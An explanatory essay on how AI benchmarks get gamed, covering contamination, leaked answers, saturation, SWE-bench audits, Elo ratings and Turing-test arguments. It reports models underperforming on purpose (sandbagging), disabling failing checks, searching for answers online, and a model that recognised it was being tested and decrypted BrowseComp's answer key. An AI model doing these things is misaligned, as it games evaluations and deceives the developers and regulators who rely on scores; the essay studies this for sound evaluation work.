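# Can AI tests resist gaming when the participants write the questions?

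## What is an AI benchmark, and what counts as gaming it?

An AI benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and outside testers use to compare AI systems. It usually resembles a school exam, with a few hundred or a few thousand questions, an answer key and a percentage score. Each question or task is called an *item*. Most AI benchmarks now test large language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models learn from enormous collections of text and produce text, computer code or mathematics on request.

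Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, add to the definition that a community of researchers typically chooses a benchmark as its shared measure. A shared benchmark makes scores comparable, but it also gives every developer a reason to prepare for the same known test.

In a *participant-written test*, unlike an exam, the people or systems taking part write the items while the test is under way. A *proposer* writes an item and a *solver* must answer it. The hope is that nobody can prepare for a question that does not exist yet. Whether that hope is justified depends on what "preparing" means for a machine and which kinds of preparation make a score misleading.

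### Training data and test data

A developer builds a model by adjusting it to fit a large body of examples, the *training data*. Testing the model on those same examples would show little, since it could have memorized them. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) describes the classical remedy, which is to draw training and test examples at random from one source and keep them apart. Patterns that held in training then hold in the test too, and the test score becomes a fair estimate of how the model will do on future examples of the same kind.

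Strictly, each new evaluation required a new sample of test items, but as a shortcut, researchers drew one sample that everybody reused. This is a *fixed test set*, a benchmark whose items are written once and used to test every system. It allows exact comparison between models that different teams built years apart.

Language models are hard to test fairly because developers train them on much of the public web, which contains the tests. *Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to giving students the problems and solutions before the exam.

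One defence is a *held-out test set*, a fixed set of test items that testers keep secret from developers. A current example is the AI Technology Evaluation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which gives models "blind data" for image-analysis tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to Defense One (2026). Secrecy is hard to keep, though, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the items to its developer's computers. Sculley and colleagues would treat a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it over a network to a model.

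A benchmark can also stop being useful without any leak. It is *saturated* when its scores no longer distinguish the best systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) counts a benchmark as saturated only if the top models' scores are within statistical noise of one another and close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores cluster well below the ceiling, the benchmark has merely stagnated, and a better kind of model may still score higher.

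Whether a gap between two models counts as noise depends partly on how the margin of error is calculated. Suppose the best model scores 90 percent on 10,000 items and the fifth-best scores 88. By the textbook formula, the margin of error on that gap is about 0.9 points, so the lead is real. Akhtar and colleagues instead replace the number of items with its square root, here 100, to stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating their analysis. The margin grows to 8.7 points, and the two models can no longer be told apart. When they recalculated their saturation index with the full item counts, benchmarks kept nearly the same order from least to most saturated, but only 18 percent stayed in the same saturation band, out of five.

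### Three ways to a higher score

Suppose a model scores 60 percent on a set of school mathematics problems and its successor scores 80. The successor may be better at mathematics. Or it may have had more practice with problems in this format, so it misunderstands fewer questions. Or its training data may have included these same problems with their solutions. The score would look the same in each case, and in practice a gain often has more than one of these causes.

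Researchers call this *construct validity*. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 conference articles, defines it as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the ability in question. *Gaming* is raising a score without a matching rise in the ability the test targets.

A high score counts as gaming when it comes from knowing the answers rather than from greater ability, whether or not the developer intended it. A developer who carelessly scrapes the answers from the web and one who deliberately trains on the answer key both end up with a score that measures memory. A model can also pick up answers during the test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns testers about models that search for benchmark answers online, disable the checks they are failing, or find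 solution files left in the testing environment.

Researchers disagree about whether practice with a benchmark's format counts as gaming it. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured how much such practice can affect scores. They compared 56 language models trained before or after November 2023, around the time developers began to report mixing exam-style material into early training. For the same amount of training computation, the newer models led by 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then gave every model the same extra practice: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. After this practice, the gap shrank to roughly half a percentage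 point on both benchmarks.

The researchers next tested the effect of question format. Two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, normally don't show the model a list of options. Instead, the tester checks which of four possible answers the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Scored this way, the newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, with all four options shown, the newer models led by about as much as they had on MMLU. Because the lead depended on the format, memorised answers are a poor explanation for it.

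Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues treat training models on the kind of task a benchmark tests as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They propose to correct for it by giving every model the same task-specific training before the test.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, take a stricter view. They count training examples as a soft form of contamination if they pose the same underlying problem as a test item in different words. In one experiment they trained Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public, on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the other half, which was not used in the extra training. A model that had become better at reasoning should also have improved on related benchmarks, but across the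 study that mostly did not happen. This evidence is weak for MuSR, because the related benchmark was so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28 percent, where blind guessing gives about 24, so the test might not have shown a real improvement.

Others draw the line in a similar place. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a paper on whether language models have minds, suggests that a familiar puzzle with new character names might reasonably count as contamination. The intuition, according to *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), is that a model that has seen three school mathematics questions may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 can complete the next by something like muscle memory. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) reports the broadest definition, under which a task is contaminated once the model has seen any instance of it. Taken literally, this definition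 would rule out mathematics tests for nearly all modern models.

Much of this dispute is about what the score is for. A buyer who wants software that answers multiple-choice questions isn't harmed if the model has practised them. But a reader who takes the score as a measure of knowledge or reasoning is misled, especially when one model has practised and its rival has not. Giving both models the same practice makes their scores comparable, but outsiders can do this only with models they are able to train. Even then, the scores may not measure knowledge or reasoning, since all the models may do worse when the problems come in another form. The definition of gaming suggests that practice counts as gaming to the extent that the gain fails to carry over to other tests of the same ability.

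### What depends on the scores

Companies advertise their benchmark results and spend money to get good ones. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computation to score highly on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. Benchmark scores also have uses beyond advertising, so a gamed score is a problem for more people than the customers who believe it.

Careful buyers use the scores too. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 request for comments on draft testing guidelines, lists procurement among the decisions that sound evaluations should inform. Developers also use scores for safety decisions. OpenAI, for example, tracks progress in autonomous software engineering as part of its Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for managing severe risks from its models. Gaming makes a system look more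 dangerous than it is if the test measures dangerous abilities, but it hides a danger if the test measures safe behaviour.

The EU AI Act also gives benchmarks a legal role. As Eriksson and colleagues describe it, they are to help establish whether high-risk systems are accurate and robust, and to help decide which general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". Rules like these can create an incentive for *sandbagging*, which means deliberately scoring low to avoid regulation. In a 2024 experiment that Eriksson and colleagues recount, researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping up their scores on harmless ones. A model can deliberately answer even a new question badly, so participant-written tests mainly guard against scores that are too high.

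### Who writes the items, and when

Test designs differ in who writes the items (experts, the public, a computer program or the competing models) and in whether they write them before a model's training, after it, or during the test. Whether an item is new depends on the model being tested, since an item written in 2024 was new to every model that existed then but not to any model trained since.

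SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 programming problems screened by experts. OpenAI published it in August 2024, before today's models were trained. In competitions on Kaggle, the platform where Sculley and colleagues worked, experts set the task after the models are trained. Organisers provide a new task with an objective scoring function, and independent teams attempt it within a time limit. A benchmark can also use secret tasks instead of new ones, as OpenAI's GDPval does with tasks written privately by professionals in each field.

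The public can also write items after a model is trained. For Adversarial NLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, paid members of the public wrote items to fool a finished model. A program can also generate new items in any quantity. In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the fixed questions of GSM8K with many controlled variants, which changed details such as names and numbers. Memorizing old answers doesn't help on such a test, but practicing the pattern still does.

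Two designs produce questions during the test. On Chatbot Arena, a public website (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024), visitors type any question they like and vote between two models' answers. In Auto-Arena, a 2024 system, two competing models answer an opening question and then ask each other follow-up questions.

### How wins and losses become ratings

A fixed test set produces a percentage score, while a contest produces a list of results, such as A beat B and C beat A, from participants who may all have faced different questions and opponents. Chatbot Arena voters have four options, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026): A is better, B is better, a tie, or both are bad. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) names two related methods the site has used to turn such results into a ranking, online Elo and Bradley–Terry.

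The Bradley–Terry model gives each participant a positive number for its strength, *p*, and assumes that A beats B with probability p_A/(p_A + p_B). A participant three times as strong as its opponent wins three times in four. The Elo system, which comes from chess, puts strength on a more convenient scale by writing *p* as 10^(E/400), where *E* is the rating. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

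P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400)).

Suppose A has a rating of 1,300 and B a rating of 1,200. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56. The probability is then 1/(1 + 0.56), so A should win about 64 percent of the time. With a lead of 400 points, A should win about 91 percent of the time. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction, because only the differences between ratings matter.

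In practice, the ratings are unknown and have to be estimated from the results. A Bradley–Terry fit uses all the results at once to find the ratings that make those results most probable. Online Elo adjusts the ratings after each contest, by a fixed step multiplied by the difference between the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) and the predicted probability. If A leads B by 100 points and the step is 20, A gains about 7 points for a win and loses about 13 for a loss. If A wins 64 of every 100 contests, the gains and losses cancel and the lead stays at 100 points.

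The formula also predicts the results of contests that never took place. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C about 76 percent of the time. This assumes that each participant has a single strength that is the same against every opponent. If C happens to be good at what A is bad at, one number per participant cannot describe the results. A rating also has no meaning outside its pool of participants. If every system in the pool improved by the same amount, their ratings would stay the same, although their scores on a fixed test set could all rise.

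## Why do fixed test sets lose their value?

A fixed test set can lose its value in two ways. Scores can rise without a matching rise in ability, or models can improve until the items no longer separate the best ones. Both happen because everyone keeps using the same items, and readers can rarely tell from a leaderboard alone which has occurred.

### Leaked answers

Suppose a model can solve half of a 100-item test on its own, but its training data included 30 of the items with their answers. It gets those 30 right from memory and half of the other 70, so it scores 65 percent. The leak adds only 15 points because the model would have solved half of the memorized items anyway. In general, if a share *m* of the items has leaked and the model's true accuracy is *p*, its score is *m* + (1 − *m*)*p*, which is too high by *m*(1 − *p*).

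A stronger model gains less from the same leak. One with a true accuracy of 90 percent would score 93, so a leak that reaches both models shrinks the gap between them from 40 points to 28. This assumes that both models remember the leaked items perfectly, but real models differ in how much they retain. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) compared models trained on two large text collections, the Pile and the training data of Meta's first Llama model. The Llama models were larger and better, and on most benchmarks they also gained more from each percent of contaminated items. Even the Pile, the less contaminated collection, contained around half or more of the items from 4 of the 13 benchmarks studied.

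Deliberately training a model on test items gives a cleaner measurement of how much they raise its scores. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers trained one copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 15,000 clean examples and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of every item in six mathematics and science benchmarks. The first copy averaged 42.5 percent on those benchmarks and the second 53.3 percent. Accuracy rose from 22 to 40 percent on one competition paper but did not change on another. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2 percent, so training on the test items required far less data but raised scores less than extensive clean training did.

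Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data, so they look for indirect signs that a model has seen the test questions. One early method was to write a new test in the style of the old one. In 2024 researchers did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and called the new test GSM1k. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) reports that models systematically did better on the old problems, some by as much as 8 percent. A gap of that size can change the order of a leaderboard, but it accounts for only a small part of a high score.

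*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a more direct method. It works on base models, which have had only the first stage of training and continue whatever text they receive. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, in order and with the correct answers. The researchers counted a question as leaked only if its full text, any options and the reference answer matched the original, ignoring capitals and spacing.

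By this standard, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 80 percent of GSM8K and 96 percent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a typo in one of the original solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced under 1 percent of GSM8K and 9 percent of HumanEval, so training on the web does not inevitably cause leaks on this scale.

The researchers then recalculated the scores of four base models on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first place to last. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points.

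This correction lowers scores too much, because it also takes away credit for items that the model could have solved without memorizing them. In the example above, it would give the model 35 percent, when its true accuracy is 50. ERNIE's GSM8K score drops from 91.2 to 17.2, but only about 20 percent of the items still count, and the published figures imply that the model solved roughly 86 percent of those. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that memorization added only about 5 points to the original score. However, the strict matching rule catches only items that the model recited word for word, so the remaining items may include memorized ones too. If they do, no calculation with the old items can recover the model's true accuracy.

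Leaks can also involve the marking scheme. In Terminal-Bench, a benchmark where models complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, hidden tests grade the result. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and gives no vocal ranges. *Benchleaking* reports that when Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, was asked to list the task's instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. Choral voices have conventional ranges, so the model could have guessed them. But an automatic judge found unstated rules of this kind in the model's lists for 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for the earlier Kimi K3, and lucky guesses are a poor explanation for such a jump between versions. While solving tasks, the newer model mentioned hidden rules on 9 of 63, and the older one on 1.

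### Reworded and translated answers

A developer can look for leaks by searching the training data for runs of words that also appear in a test. This catches copies, but a paraphrase can share few such runs with the original, and a translation shares almost none. Spiesberger and colleagues found in an experiment that training on reworded test items can still raise a model's score.

Soofi S, an open model that a German research consortium released in July 2026, was accidentally trained on reworded test questions. The mistake came to light later that month. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), the team had created training data by rewording the training portions of 25 benchmarks. Its software selected those portions by label. GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, has no training portion, but Hugging Face, a website where researchers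 share datasets, files the entire test under the default label "train". The training data therefore included reworded GPQA questions in English and machine-translated German.

Nobody on the team noticed that GPQA questions had got into the model's training data. The model's GPQA score rose from 32.3 to 43.4 during training, but the rise was steady and other benchmarks improved by similar amounts. Outsiders found the questions by reading the training data, which the consortium had published. The consortium then dropped GPQA from its results, recalculated the averages of all 16 models in its comparison and reported that their order had not changed. A further search found three more benchmarks that had got into the data the same way, though the consortium had not used them to evaluate the model.

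The Decoder quotes participants who present the episode as proof that openness works. It is also a warning about closed models, because most leading developers don't publish their training data. Outsiders could not have found the same mistake in those models by the same route, and the developer's own score charts would not have revealed it. Nobody knows how much of the 11-point rise came from the leaked questions.

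### Practice with the same kind of task

A model can also become good at a benchmark by training on similar items, without having seen any from the benchmark itself. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that practice with a test's format can account for most of newer models' lead over older ones.

One way to detect such practice is to change the tasks slightly. MaxxBench, from 2026, alters the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark, DeepSWE, and updates the hidden tests to match. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8 percent on the original tasks to 62.5 percent on the altered ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8 to 68.0 percent. The paper interprets these drops as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the models had adapted to the particular tasks rather than to programming in general. The altered tasks may also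 be somewhat harder, and scores alone can't separate the two explanations.

Sharma and Chopra made a far bigger change. They asked five models to solve 80 programming problems in Python, JavaScript and five deliberately strange "esoteric" languages. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python or JavaScript. The best result in the esoteric languages was 11 percent, and no model solved any problem in Whitespace, a language that consists only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. The models had the full documentation of each language, and three worked examples barely helped.

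The experiment shows that programming scores depend strongly on how familiar the language is. It is weaker evidence that the Python scores are inflated, because a good human programmer would also struggle to write a sorting algorithm in Whitespace.

Similarity to the training data matters within a single benchmark too. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 comparison on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short programming problems. Models did far better on the problems most like their training data than on those least like it, with gaps of 32 to 62.5 percent. Problems common in training data may also be easier, so part of this gap would probably exist without contamination.

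### Choosing the best of many versions

Even a secret test can be gamed by a developer who sees only the scores. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model, runs them all on the same 500 items and publishes the highest score. All 20 have a true accuracy of 70 percent, but luck spreads their scores out. The standard error, the typical distance between a score and the true accuracy, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.0205,

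or about 2.05 percentage points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of 20 scores lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true accuracy. The developer can therefore expect to publish about 73.8 percent, a gain of 3.8 points for a model that is no better than the other 19.

Trying more versions brings diminishing returns. The best of 100 would gain about 5.1 points, compared with 3.8 for the best of 20. A larger test reduces the gain more effectively. With 5,000 items instead of 500, the best of 20 would gain only 1.2 points. The gain also shrinks if the versions tend to fail on the same items, as versions of one model often do. A correlation of 0.75 between their scores would halve the 3.8 points. Some developers have used a similar tactic on Chatbot Arena, privately testing several versions of a model before publishing one.

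Replications suggest that this kind of selection, repeated by a whole field for years, did little harm to the classic benchmarks, although researchers once feared it had made them worthless. One team followed the original method to build a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. Models scored lower on the new set but kept nearly the same order, and the team attributed the drop mostly to slightly harder photographs. A review of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, which show entrants their scores on one part of the test data and rank them on another, also found little overfitting.

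These results are reassuring about selection, but they don't apply to leaks. The ImageNet and Kaggle models generally learned from training data that the organisers had kept separate from the test, whereas a language model may have been trained on the test itself.

### Looking up the answers during the test

Many models can now search the web while they work, so a model can find a test item online that it never saw in training. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, calls this *search-time contamination*. On three common benchmarks, its researchers found that search agents came across both the question and its answer for about 3 percent of items, often on Hugging Face. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that they had found the answer there.

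A more elaborate case came from BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find obscure facts online. Its makers encrypted the answers so that a search would not reveal them. The Decoder reports that, during one problem, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 inferred that it might be taking a test. It worked through a list of known benchmarks, ruling out one after checking 122 of its questions, and eventually identified BrowseComp. The decryption program was public, and its code contained the password. The model wrote its own version of the program, found a copy of the encrypted file in a format it could open, and decrypted all 1,266 answers.

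The effect on the published score was tiny. In a revised report on the model, Anthropic lists 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways when several copies worked together. The company blocked the leaking pages and reran those 11 problems. The model still solved 8, so its score fell by three problems, from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. The case matters more because it suggests how these protections can fail. Encryption with a public password stops a web crawler from collecting readable answers, but not a model that can find the password and write a program to decrypt the answers. Blocking known pages works only until someone uploads another copy.

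### Faulty items

Every large test contains some mistakes, such as a wrong answer in the key or a question with two defensible answers. They do little harm until scores get high. Suppose 5 items in 100 have the wrong answer in the key. When the best model scores 60 percent, these items make up an eighth of its failures. When it scores 94 percent, they make up five of the six. At that point, the leading models' scores differ mainly because of how the models answer the faulty items, and a model can score above 95 percent only by giving wrong answers that match the key.

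This makes faulty items useful for detecting whether a model has seen the test. A model that meets a requirement nobody told it about has either guessed well or seen the answer before. Such evidence played a large part in discrediting SWE-bench Verified, which was the standard test of AI programming for two years.

### The rise and fall of SWE-bench

The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023. Each item comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects, where a user had reported a problem and a programmer had fixed it. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write a working fix of its own. It never sees the tests that grade its work. Some check that the problem is gone, and others check that nothing else has broken.

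Many items turned out to be vague or unfair. In 2024 OpenAI hired software engineers to review 1,699 of them, three to an item, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Developers soon quoted the score in nearly every major release. Progress then slowed, and the top score rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the test.

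OpenAI picked out 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4 percent). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One task, for example, asks for a program to use Python's type hints in its diagrams, but the tests fail any solution without a function called `get_annotation`. In another 26, the tests check for features that the description doesn't ask for. In one of these, a programmer had fixed three separate problems at once, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only the third.

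Those 82 tasks are about 16 percent of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible, a flawless engineer who followed the descriptions would score at most 84 percent, only 3 points above the best model at the time. The true limit is less clear, because OpenAI called the tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", and an engineer can pass some by correctly guessing a function's name.

OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't mention. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the parameter was added around version 4.1 of Django, the software involved, and guessed that hidden tests would check for it.

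To see whether other developers' models had the same knowledge, OpenAI set up an automated interrogation. It gave GPT-5 the description, the official fix and the tests for each task, and had it question three models over 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. A second model judged how much the answers revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 had not given the solution away. All three models turned out to know some of the tasks:

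- GPT-5.2 received a fragment of one task's description and produced the official fix, including the exact condition that the programmer had added.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function changed in another task and quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identification number to reproduce details of the description and the fix, down to the line numbers.

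OpenAI's examples show that the material was in the training data of three competing companies, but not how far it raised their scores, because OpenAI didn't publish a count of contaminated tasks. The projects are also popular, so a model could have learned a fix from the project's own history without training on the benchmark, which would have the same effect on its score.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised others to do the same. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The same interrogation had found contamination there too, but less often, and no model had recited a complete fix.

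The recommendation lasted five months. Top scores on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and in July 2026 OpenAI published another audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined these by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately and judged 249 broken. Those counts are 27 and 34 percent of the 731 tasks, and OpenAI estimated the share at about 30 percent. The real share could be higher, since nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same scrutiny.

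Some tasks again had overly strict tests or missing requirements, and some had descriptions that misled the model. The engineers put 9.4 percent of the benchmark in a fourth group, where the tests were so lax that an incomplete solution could pass.

Without the lax tasks, the engineers' 34 percent falls to about 25 percent, and the faults in those remaining tasks mostly work against a correct solution. A model that failed all of them and solved every other task would score about 75 percent, yet the best score was 80. Some of the excess may come from good guesses about unstated requirements, and some from access to the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, had already removed SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored histories.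 According to Ganhotra, OpenAI itself had attached a note to its SWE-Bench Pro score in April, saying that "labs have noted evidence of memorization".

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and asked for new benchmarks that experienced programmers write specifically for testing. It attributes many of the faults to the source material. Programmers write tests to check one change, often after a long discussion that the problem report doesn't record, and have no reason to allow for other solutions. Ganhotra objects that OpenAI published the conclusions of both audits but not its verdict on each task. Outsiders therefore can't check the verdicts or calculate a score on the sound tasks alone. This matters because OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks grade.

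### Tests that models outgrow

A test can lose its value without any of these mechanisms. In the spring of 2026, 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions with known answers, most of them during a three-day workshop, and tried them on leading models (Zibrowius, 2026, *Benchmarks in Leipzig*). After one attempt by each of five models, 41 questions remained unsolved. Twenty attempts by each of three models reduced this to 16, and a final round with two models that reason at greater length left 2.

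Models had solved nearly all the questions by the time the test's makers announced it. Memorized answers are an unlikely explanation, because the questions were new. But a question counted as solved if any attempt by any model succeeded, which makes the result look stronger than a normal score would. A single model with one attempt would have left many more questions unsolved.

Akhtar and colleagues looked for the causes of saturation across 60 benchmarks. Their index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the standard error of that gap:

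saturation = exp(−(gap / standard error)²).

The index is close to 1 when the top models are tied and close to 0 when they are clearly apart. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks scored 0.7 or more, which the researchers call high saturation. The index measures only how tightly the top models cluster and treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so some of the 29 may have merely stagnated.

The study tested several popular ideas about what keeps a benchmark useful, and the data did not support most of them. Benchmarks with open-ended questions lasted no longer than those with multiple-choice questions. Benchmarks in several languages seemed to last longer, but they were also younger. The most consistent factors were age and size. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43 percent were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those over five years old. That difference is not statistically significant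 by itself, but age was still one of the two strongest factors when the researchers analysed all the factors together.

Part of the effect of size comes from the formula itself. In the earlier example of a 10,000-item test, where the best model scores 90 percent and the fifth-best 88, the index is 0.82, which counts as high. If the same two scores came from a million items, the standard error would be smaller and the index would be 0.13, which counts as low. The result isn't wrong, because larger tests measure small differences better, but it is weak evidence about whether large tests are harder for models to master or to game.

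The most surprising finding is that hidden test data gave no protection. Akhtar and colleagues list the belief that it does among the "myths" their study refutes. The evidence is weaker than that suggests, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks had private data, and comparing 4 with 56 could easily miss a real benefit. Secrecy could also still work well against leaks, because a secret test saturates anyway when models become good at the task, and the index cannot distinguish that from cheating.

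The researchers see more promise in having experts write the items. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, and a few, such as the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI, still separated the top models after years of use. Remaining differences in age make this comparison less certain too. Saturation is not always a problem, because the leading models should tie near the top of a sound test if they have mastered its subject.

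### Can a fixed test be repaired?

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) sums up his view that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable". Hardt, Dominguez-Olmedo and Dorner proposed one repair, which is to give models equal practice before the test.

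That remedy addresses only unequal practice. It can't remove answers a model has already memorized, correct a faulty answer key or make an easy test hard again. It is also meant to produce a fair ranking rather than a meaningful percentage. That goal is reasonable if ImageNet is a guide, since models' scores changed on new photographs but their order stayed mostly the same.

Because items leak and some are faulty, organisers should be more open about the test itself. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard should have an "audit trail" stating what reviewers found and removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain and what the organisers did to limit leaks. If part of the test is cleaner than the rest, the audit trail would include a second score for that part. Such audits are coming to require less human work, because AI models can now do much of the inspection, as they did for SWE-Bench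 Pro. An audit can show that a score is unreliable, but if most of the items have leaked, too few sound ones remain to produce a reliable one.

At that point the organisers need new items. Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular updates, rotating hidden subsets and a rule, set in advance, for when to retire a benchmark. But as models improve, only the hardest items still distinguish the best models from each other, and few people can write such items and be sure of the answers. Each replacement is therefore likely to cost more than the last and, if models keep improving at the present rate, to stay useful for less time. Everyone who reads the scores benefits, including the funder's competitors and customers, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to pay.

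## Why should a question nobody has seen be harder to game?

Stored answers help only if the matching questions come up, so an examiner who can ask anything is harder to game than a printed exam. The best-known early proposal for testing machine intelligence relied on this freedom. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) describes a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The interrogator may bring up almost any subject. In Turing's sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of two five-digit numbers and a move in a chess endgame.

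Turing compared the game to an oral exam, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined an interrogator questioning a machine about its sonnet, which compares someone to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would work, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The interrogator then points out that Christmas is a winter's day. Each question depends on the previous answer, so a student who has memorized the poem and a page of notes soon runs out of prepared replies.

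### Can a machine store every answer?

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could hold an hour's conversation using only stored replies. A person can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so a huge team could in principle write down every one in which the second speaker's replies all make sense, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each further reply from the interrogator, it keeps only the conversations that match everything so far and picks again. The machine would respond sensibly to anything, yet in Block's view it would have "the intelligence of a toaster".

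Block concluded that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence, because it also matters how a system produces its replies. Philosophers still dispute this. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence.

The size of the table matters more to someone designing a test. Block assumed 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, a figure he called arbitrary, and about 100 sentences in an hour. That makes (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. Block argued that the machine needed only to be logically possible, because his argument was about the concept of intelligence. He added that it might be physically possible too, if matter somewhere in the universe is infinitely divisible and a small space can therefore hold unlimited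 information.

A test only has to deal with machines that could exist. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculated how long a conversation must be before no physically possible table could cover it. He estimated that the universe can hold at most 10^184 bits of information, and rounded this up to 10^200 to be safe. He argues, against Block, that physics sets such a limit however finely matter can be divided. English carries about one bit per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of plausible texts. At 670 characters (about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech), there are more than 10^200 plausible texts, and a table with an entry for each would not fit in the universe. The result hardly depends on the exact limit, since a conversation of 800 words would still be enough if the universe could hold 10^1000 times as much information.

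This shows that the table must have gaps, but an examiner asks only a few questions and might miss them. Shieber therefore added a second argument, about sampling. Imagine a black dartboard with a red region of unknown size. If someone throws 100 darts at random and 75 land in the red, the region almost certainly covers more than half the board. In the same way, if a system can answer only half of all possible questions, the chance that it gets at least three-quarters of *k* random ones right is at most

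e^(−k/16).

For 100 questions this limit is about 1 in 500, and an exact calculation gives about 1 in 3.5 million. Computer scientists call this kind of procedure an *interactive proof*. The examiner asks random questions, and the examiner's chance of being fooled shrinks rapidly with each one but never reaches zero.

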